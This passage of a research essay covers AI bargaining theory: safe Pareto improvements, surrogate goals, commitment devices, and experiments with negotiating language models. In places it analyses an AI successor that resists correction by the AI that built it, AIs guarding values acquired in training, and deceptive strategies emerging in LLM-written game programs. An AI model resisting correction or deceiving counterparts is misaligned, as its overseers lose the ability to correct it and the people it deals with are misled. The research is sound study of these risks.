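Renegotiation can also tempt a player to choose a tougher default. Without it, Rosa should insist on slot 1 only if the chance q that Tom will yield is more than one third. If she expects every clash to end in slot 3, insisting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Giving in is worth 1, so insisting is better whenever q is above zero. This is like moral hazard in insurance, where people take more risks because someone else will cover part of the loss.

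Tom will therefore want some assurance that Rosa isn't asking for more because he renegotiates. DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that might provide it, and describes both as provisional:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

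When players choose their programs simultaneously, renegotiation programs of this kind satisfy participation independence. Rosa's default is fixed before her program reads Tom's, so his decision can't affect what she demands. But she may violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that Tom will yield and expects him to renegotiate if he doesn't. Insisting is then worth 1.4 to her, so she insists. If she had known that he wouldn't renegotiate, insisting would have been worth only 0.6, and she would have submitted "always slot 2".

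If Tom insists on slot 2, he therefore gets 1 instead of 3, because Rosa expected him to renegotiate. He can't avoid this in a simultaneous game, since she doesn't see his decision before making hers. But if he could publicly rule out renegotiation before she chose, he would want to, for the same reason that Schelling's buyer makes his bet. If Rosa satisfied foreknowledge independence, she would submit "always slot 2" whether or not Tom was willing to renegotiate, so he would gain nothing by refusing. She would have to give up an expected 0.4 to reassure him.

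DiGiovanni and colleagues proved their results only for simultaneous commitments. In the agenda, DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't depend on this, but says this needs a more careful check. An agent might influence others by announcing its commitment first. Advanced AIs might even respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind another AI's commitment, as well as the commitment itself. It is also an open question whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider it important, but that the precise argument for it is less clear than the one for participation independence.

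Both conditions are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in circumstances that didn't arise. In a program game, Tom can read Rosa's code and see how it would have responded to a program that never renegotiates, but he can't tell from the code alone which default she would have chosen if she had expected him to refuse. Outside a program game, he might not be able to verify either one.

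An agent might avoid part of this problem with a surrogate goal, a new goal that it gives its successor to attract threats that would otherwise target the old one. Suppose a rival would have threatened to destroy the agent's factory. The agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about a worthless statue than about the factory, and that gives in to threats against the statue as often as the agent would have given in to threats against the factory. If the statue is slightly cheaper to destroy, the rival will threaten the statue instead. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out its threat, the agent loses nothing it originally valued.

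The rival may then need to verify only that the successor has the new goal, not how it would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni lists this as a question for research. The order probably matters, because an agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal may ask for too much, knowing that any threat will target something it doesn't care about. A successor that already has the surrogate goal has reason to be more careful, because it would lose something by its own standards if a threat were carried out.

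### Commitments that others can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for SPIs that don't require anyone to inspect a program or a mind. They use commitments that an observer can check by watching what the players do, and that a court or a concern for reputation could enforce.

In the main example, two countries dispute part of a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or by sending its navy. If only one sends its navy, it wins, and if both do, they fight. Each could also claim the full seaway, including the other country's waters, but neither would by default, because this is worse for it whatever the other does.

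The countries agree to play a token game first. Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have already promised to carry out a particular plan for each combination of choices. The table shows how the payoffs change.

| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
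| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Some of these plans use claims that the countries would never make by default. For example, to produce payoffs of 5 and 2, both claim the full seaway, and a lottery decides which of them uses its navy. With probability two thirds, the first country uses its navy and gets 8, while the second gets −1. Otherwise, the roles and payoffs are reversed. If both write "navy", they toss a coin to decide whether they both announce or actually fight, which halves the risk of war.

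Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2, so the countries' incentives stay the same. In either game, a country should choose its navy if it thinks the other has less than a 3/13 chance (about 23%) of doing the same. When Rosa and Tom replaced only their clash with slot 3, the minimum chance of the other yielding that made insisting worthwhile fell from one third to zero. The token game avoids adding to the temptation to insist because it improves the other outcomes in proportion.

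However, such a game isn't always available. In Chicken, the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves are already efficient. A safe improvement has to leave them unchanged, and any rescaling of this kind that does so also leaves the other outcomes unchanged. Players who can prove what they would have done by default have more options, because they can agree to replace only the bad outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an SPI then exists whenever the default could lead to an inefficient outcome. They acknowledge that proving one's default is a demanding requirement, though it might be possible for someone known to be following another person's recommendation.

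*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes how players can also gain by selling a security to an outside bettor, assuming that they can freely transfer payoffs. In the Chicken game from earlier, the drivers could write down their choices and promise never to crash. If both write "drive on", they swerve instead and each pays the bettor 10, which is as much as each would lose in a crash. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each chooses "drive on" 10% of the time, so a bettor who expects this has a 1% chance of receiving 20 and should pay up to 0.20 for the security. At that price, each driver receives 0.10, which raises their average payoff from −0.10 to 0.

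The bettor must not be able to influence the drivers, and they must not make any other commitments before the sale. Otherwise, they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that SPIs became much more common when players could pay each other or commit to giving up some of their own payoff. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on an SPI, because they created more ways to divide the gains.

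### A rigid stance inside a flexible program

In another example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands that half of the successor's values be its own. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it is refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but if the demands clash, both propose that each side try to take over without using the device. The agents still fight without reaching agreement, but they avoid the most destructive part of the conflict.

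Renegotiation may even require a player to hold its stance more firmly, as a version of the war lottery shows. Suppose a territory is worth 100, the first party would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would reduce each party's payoff by 30. War is then worth 30 to the first party and 10 to the second. If the first party demands 80, the second does better to accept the remaining 20 than to fight. But if a lottery replaces the war, the second party would rather refuse, because refusing is then worth 40.

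The first party foresees this and won't agree to the lottery unless the second still responds to its demands as if refusal meant war. The second party must therefore accept 20 even when it could expect 40 by refusing. The first party, in turn, must not demand more because conflict has become less harmful. Both have to preserve their concessions as well as their demands, and an agent might protect these from revision much as it protects a goal.

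This protection can be narrower than goal guarding, because an agent that wants to reassure a counterpart only has to prevent changes in its stance that are caused by the renegotiation. It could still lower its demand on learning that the territory was worth less, or raise it because a new buyer had appeared, as long as it would have done the same without the SPI. The theorems allow for such a flexible default, but they apply equally to a default that never changes. An agent's preference for renegotiating conflict when no earlier commitment has ruled it out is therefore weak evidence about whether it will be willing to revise its demands.

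## An AI that binds its successor to a bargaining stance

Renegotiation programs limit the damage when two demands clash, but they leave the demands as they are. If an AI bargains through a successor, it can also choose how firmly the successor will hold its demand. A person who wants their negotiator to hold firm usually has to rely on a contract, which the person and the negotiator can rewrite. An AI that trains its own successor might be able to build the demand into the successor itself.

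### Two successors that both demand 60%

In DiGiovanni's scenario, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify the other's move. Suppose the resource is worth 100, successors that are free to bargain split it equally, and a fight destroys it. An AI that locks in 60 gets 10 more than an equal split if the other successor is free, because that successor does better to accept 40 than to fight. If both AIs lock in 60, their successors fight and both get nothing.

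Each AI could instead add an exit clause, so that its successor demands 60 unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni warns that each AI may still prefer an unconditional demand, in case a rival exploits the clause. Even a rival that can't see the clause in time may demand more because it expects one.

How much the clause encourages such demands depends on how far the successor will retreat. Suppose each AI either makes a firm demand or uses the clause. If both successors have the clause, they withdraw their demands and split the resource equally. If only one has it and its rival makes a firm demand, the successor with the clause retreats, but only to a fixed minimum, so the rival does best to demand everything above that minimum. The table describes the equilibrium in which both AIs randomise between the two options.

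| Minimum the successor will accept | Best firm demand | Chance that each AI is firm | Chance of a clash | Each AI expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 25 | 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

A clause with a high minimum prevents most clashes, while one that lets the successor give up nearly everything gives rivals a strong reason to make firm demands. But if the successor can go below the minimum, rivals will ask for more than the minimum allows. So even the more flexible stance needs one part that the successor can't revise.

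### Why failure counts against a stance but not against a goal

Suppose an AI wants as much computing power as possible for climate research. If it learns that it will get very little, it has reason to try a different plan, but its current goal gives it no reason to care less about climate research.

Its demand for 60% of the computing power is only a means to that research. If the rival can't back down and the only choice is between 40% and nothing, taking the 40% serves the research goal better.

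A stance could still become as fixed as a goal in at least three ways. An agent might keep its stance because rivals could exploit an agent they know will revise it. The AI might make its successor value the stance as an end in itself. Or the agent might judge its stance by a decision theory that it has no reason to change and that doesn't treat a rival's refusal as a reason to give way.

### When rivals would exploit a willingness to revise

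An agent that backs down after one refusal may face tougher demands in all its other bargains. It might therefore carry out a threat that has already failed, even though doing so now hurts it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier examines whether that is rational, using the example of two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. The first proposes to stop helping, because the second needs the lane and will maintain it alone if necessary. The second threatens to let the whole lane decay.

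If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, they will have no usable lane. Had they made no threat, they would have maintained the lane alone and been better off. Gauthier concludes that carrying out the threat would be irrational, and that a rational person who realises this can't sincerely make it. By his test, a person should act on an earlier commitment only if they can expect to end up better off than if they had never made it.

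Promises of help often pass this test. If a farmer gets help with the harvest by sincerely promising to help in return, keeping the promise takes work, but the farmer is still better off than if each had harvested alone. The demand for 60 fails the test when a rival refuses it, because fighting leaves the AI with nothing, and without the commitment it would have had at least 40.

Applied to one commitment at a time, the test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, mutual help is worth 8 to a farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising help is therefore worth 6.4 on average, more than harvesting alone. But if mutual help turns out to be worth nothing, keeping the promise leaves the farmer worse off than never having made it, so the test releases them. The neighbour foresees this and expects only 8 on average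 from helping, compared with 9 from not helping, so they make no deal.

Gauthier therefore also applies the test to whole policies. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor that cuts prices, but still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose an AI will divide ten resources, each worth 100 and each with a different rival. It would get 50 from each without a commitment. The table shows whether its policy of demanding 60 passes the test.

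| Outcome of the ten bargains | Total with the policy | Total without it | Should the AI carry out the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rivals accept, one refuses and the AI gets nothing from it | 540 | 500 | Yes |
| Eight accept, two refuse and the AI gets nothing from them | 480 | 500 | No |
| Nine accept, one refuses and the resulting war costs the AI 200 | 340 | 500 | No |

The third case is what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat. It can look attractive beforehand. If each rival has only a 1% chance of refusing, each bargain is worth 57.4 on average, compared with 50 without the threat. But if one rival refuses, war leaves the AI 250 worse off in that bargain, and it can gain at most 90 from the other nine. By Gauthier's test, the AI shouldn't carry out the threat, so it couldn't have made the threat sincerely.

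Gauthier earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it is rational to make a threat, it is also rational to carry it out. Parfit (2001) illustrates the problem with that view. Someone keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to make you their slave, so you acquire a disposition to ignore threats. In a momentary lapse, they threaten to blow you both up unless you give them a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it is rational to ignore this threat even though you know that you will both die. On his later view, ignoring it is rational only if your disposition has actually made your life go better, and here the disposition is about to end your life.

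An agent that follows the later view will keep a stance through occasional failures, but drop it once keeping it would lose more than the whole policy could gain. It would hold the stance more firmly than an agent that looks only at what happens next, but less firmly than it would hold a goal. The AI with ten rivals would give up its demand after the second refusal, while an agent guarding a goal would keep that goal after any number of failures.

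Gauthier acknowledges that this leaves rational agents unable to make some threats that would have benefited them. A person in that position could try to become irrational in a way that made those threats possible. Gauthier thinks a good account of rationality shouldn't require this, but his objection wouldn't stop an AI from building a successor that ignored the test. He also suggests that fully rational agents might have no use for threats, because the best policy may be to resist anyone who makes them. In that case, the AI would gain nothing from such a successor.

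### A stance that the successor values for its own sake

DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values as a form of commitment. Rivals may find such a change easier to verify than a policy, as with a surrogate goal.

Suppose the climate-research AI builds a successor that values each unit of computing power at 1 but dislikes settling for less than 60. The rival has locked in a demand for 60, so the successor can get either 40 units or nothing.

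| Strength of the dislike | Value of accepting 40 | Value of fighting | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0 | Accepts |
| 50 | −10 | 0 | Fights |

The stronger dislike works like the forfeit in Schelling's bet, except that no third party could cancel it. The successor won't remove it either, because without the dislike it would accept 40, which it currently values at −10. By its present values, it does better to keep the dislike and fight, so the goal-guarding argument applies in full.

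The AI that built the successor wanted computing power for research, so it would now prefer the 40 units. If it still exists, it has reason to correct the successor, and the successor has reason to resist. A successor can therefore defend a bargaining stance as if it were a goal, even though the AI that chose the stance wanted it only as a means.

An AI can sometimes get the same bargaining behaviour without changing what its successor values. DiGiovanni makes this point about surrogate goals, which draw threats towards something the agent didn't originally care about. The successor only has to be as likely to give in to a threat against the new target as to an equally credible threat against its original goal; it doesn't have to care about the new target. If the AI sets a demand through such a policy, the successor keeps its original goal as its only goal and can still recognise when the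 policy is failing. That makes the policy easier to correct, but perhaps harder for rivals to trust.

### When the decision theory doesn't correct itself

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between options based on an agent's goals and beliefs. Suppose two AIs have the same goal and both believe that 90% of rivals will yield to a demand for 60, while an agent without a fixed demand gets 50 on average. Each has just met a rival that refused the demand.

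The first AI considers only future payoffs. It can get 40 by giving way or nothing by insisting, so it gives way. The second is updateless, so it follows the policy that was best before it met any rival. At that point, always insisting was worth 54 on average, which is more than 50, so it insists and gets nothing.

The second AI expected one rival in ten to refuse, so the refusal doesn't show it that its rule is wrong. The two AIs don't disagree about any fact, so more evidence or better predictions wouldn't necessarily lead them to agree. DiGiovanni, citing Cooper and colleagues, writes that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves. Later AIs might therefore inherit the attitudes of earlier AIs or of people, even if nobody deliberately locked them in.

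A decision theory resembles a goal in that an agent uses it to judge proposals for changing it. But some decision theories lead an agent to replace them, as when an agent that updates on everything decides to become updateless. The second AI also doesn't have to care about the number 60. If it had started out expecting only 70% of rivals to yield, insisting would have been worth 42 on average and it would never have adopted the demand. It keeps its way of judging demands, and keeps this demand only because that method supports it.

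### Committing in stages

An AI could settle parts of its stance early and leave the rest open. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows for this by dividing an encounter between two AIs into two phases. The second phase starts once each AI knows which program the other has committed to. Each then reports its demands and what it will do if talks fail. They either reach an agreement or carry out those plans.

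Before that point, each can do three things at any time:

- It can make a credible commitment that restricts which program it will use, although news of this may take time to reach the other side.
- It can open or close an information channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for instance by thinking further or by developing better ways to commit.

A commitment in this model can be partial. Alice could delegate to a successor with a surrogate goal, or to one trained to follow a particular decision theory, without fixing what it will demand. She could also publish a specification that requires her successor to bargain impartially. She might then wait to choose a specific program until she has learned more or can make more sophisticated commitments.

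Waiting is dangerous if Bob can take advantage of it. Suppose Alice intends to use a program that accepts no less than half, but can't prove this to Bob for another month. If he locks in a demand for 80% and she finds out, she may decide to take the remaining 20%. So she blocks all incoming information for the month and shows Bob that she has. His demand can then no longer influence her choice, and her program would reject it and a fight would follow, so he has less reason to make it. But Bob may have blocked incoming information for the same reason, and so may not know that Alice has too.

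Learning that Bob has locked in 80% may give Alice a reason to accept less, but it gives her no reason to change her goals. She closes the channel to avoid finding out about Bob's commitment because she still treats her stance as a means to her goals and expects that she might abandon it.

She might also learn something and then deliberately forget it. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study agents that can credibly commit to forgetting. They suggest using trusted execution environments, secure areas of a computer chip that let outsiders verify which code is running inside. An agent that has verifiably forgotten past offers can't use them to support a reputation for toughness, which might remove some delays in bargaining. Forgetting can therefore make an agent more flexible, whereas Alice's closed channel makes her firmer. Either method fails if the agent can keep a hidden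 copy of the information, and researchers have extracted data from such secure areas.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* is a qualitative framework, so it doesn't predict how often AIs will choose partial commitments over complete ones. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. It also considers only two agents at a time, which leaves out what an agent could gain with other rivals from a reputation for firmness. It doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly, reach an equilibrium or come to share a decision theory, so two careful agents could still lock in incompatible demands.

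### Early rules that shut out later renegotiation

People could also make a stance rigid by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who try to prevent misalignment by forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a change, so the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal even if doing so would make further conflict less destructive. The developers could have avoided this, at little extra risk, by allowing that one change if the AI couldn't consult any human.

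This AI may not want to guard its bargaining stance. Its developers wrote a rule to prevent changes in its goals, but the rule also stops it from changing its stance, which removes one of its ways of renegotiating conflict.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. The AIs or the people directing them might first make crude commitments that are incompatible with such improvements. They might also wait too long to agree on an improvement. If agreement is harder once one side has committed, an AI that merely keeps its options open could lose this option when its rival commits first. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect such scenarios and, if possible, turn them into a short checklist of warning signs for developers and AIs.

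The Center also plans to test how current language models reason about these choices. The tests would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for such a commitment, and whether they fail to gather relevant information before a high-stakes decision when they have the time and tools. The researchers intend to start with conversations and then test negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni reports that current models have mostly been poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

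DiGiovanni is also unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones, and expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. The planned tests would show whether a model makes hasty commitments, but not necessarily whether it resists giving them up later.

### What AI agents do when they can commit

Experiments on commitment between AI agents have mostly tested whether it helps them cooperate. The most detailed one considered here is *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of language models played a board game. Each player crosses a four-by-four board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue,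 so they often need each other's help.

Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. In some games, they could first spend up to eight turns negotiating a binding contract. In one type of contract, a program transferred the agreed chips when a player moved onto a listed square, and a player who had run out of the chips it owed scored zero for the game. In another type, the contract was the text of the negotiation, and a separate language model judged at each turn whether that text covered the move.

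Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. Without contracts, players failed on average to make 32% of the payments they had promised, by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Contracts enforced by a program raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

On 20 of the boards, neither player could finish without the other's help. The type of contract mattered a great deal there.

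| Type of contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Plain language, interpreted by a judge | 46% |
| Enforced by a program | 79% |

The plain-language contracts did worse than no contract because the models made fewer additional trades. Both types of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips from the other. When models refused further trades, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time under plain-language contracts and 74% of the time under those enforced by a program. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on the existing contract. The models could have made extra trades without changing it, so they seem to have overestimated what it covered, though their behavior looks a little like clinging to a commitment.

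The models also made little use of bargaining power. On 40 boards, only one player needed help. Contracts enforced by a program raised that player's average score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. The results were often much more unequal when the contracts divided points instead of chips. The stronger player gained a net average of 7.4 points when it made take-it-or-leave-it offers.

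Wyse and colleagues ran most combinations of model, board and contract only once, and they call for tests with more capable models. They also leave renegotiation for future work, so their players couldn't change a contract once it was in force. The experiment shows that binding agreements can help language models cooperate, but not whether the models would keep an agreement if they had the choice after learning that it was harmful.

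In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, they must carry it out; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

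This solves the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who propose cooperation and both commit get 2 each. If either declines, both are free to defect, and each gets nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because neither player can trick the other into cooperating alone. In their experiments, agents trained with this method earned more than those trained with several alternatives, including binding contracts that transfer rewards. But each commitment covers only the current step, after which the agents make new proposals, so they never have to decide whether to revise a lasting demand.

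Other researchers have had language models write programs that can read an opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising strategies all emerged, and they traced how the programs changed over repeated games. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's code, with payoffs and checks for programming errors as feedback. They report that this works in several simple coordination games and in one where players move around a grid to collect food. Because their method requires the model to keep revising its program, it can't test whether a model would resist revision.

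None of these experiments tests whether an AI guards a bargaining stance. Other research has found that language models sometimes act to protect values they acquired in training, but those values are not stances adopted as a means to something else. A direct test would give a model a goal and a demand that serves it, then show the model that the demand now works against the goal. Researchers could see whether the model accepts a change to the demand more readily than a change to the goal. They would also need to vary whether rivals can observe the change, because a model that refuses only when rivals are watching may be protecting its bargaining position without valuing the demand for its own sake.
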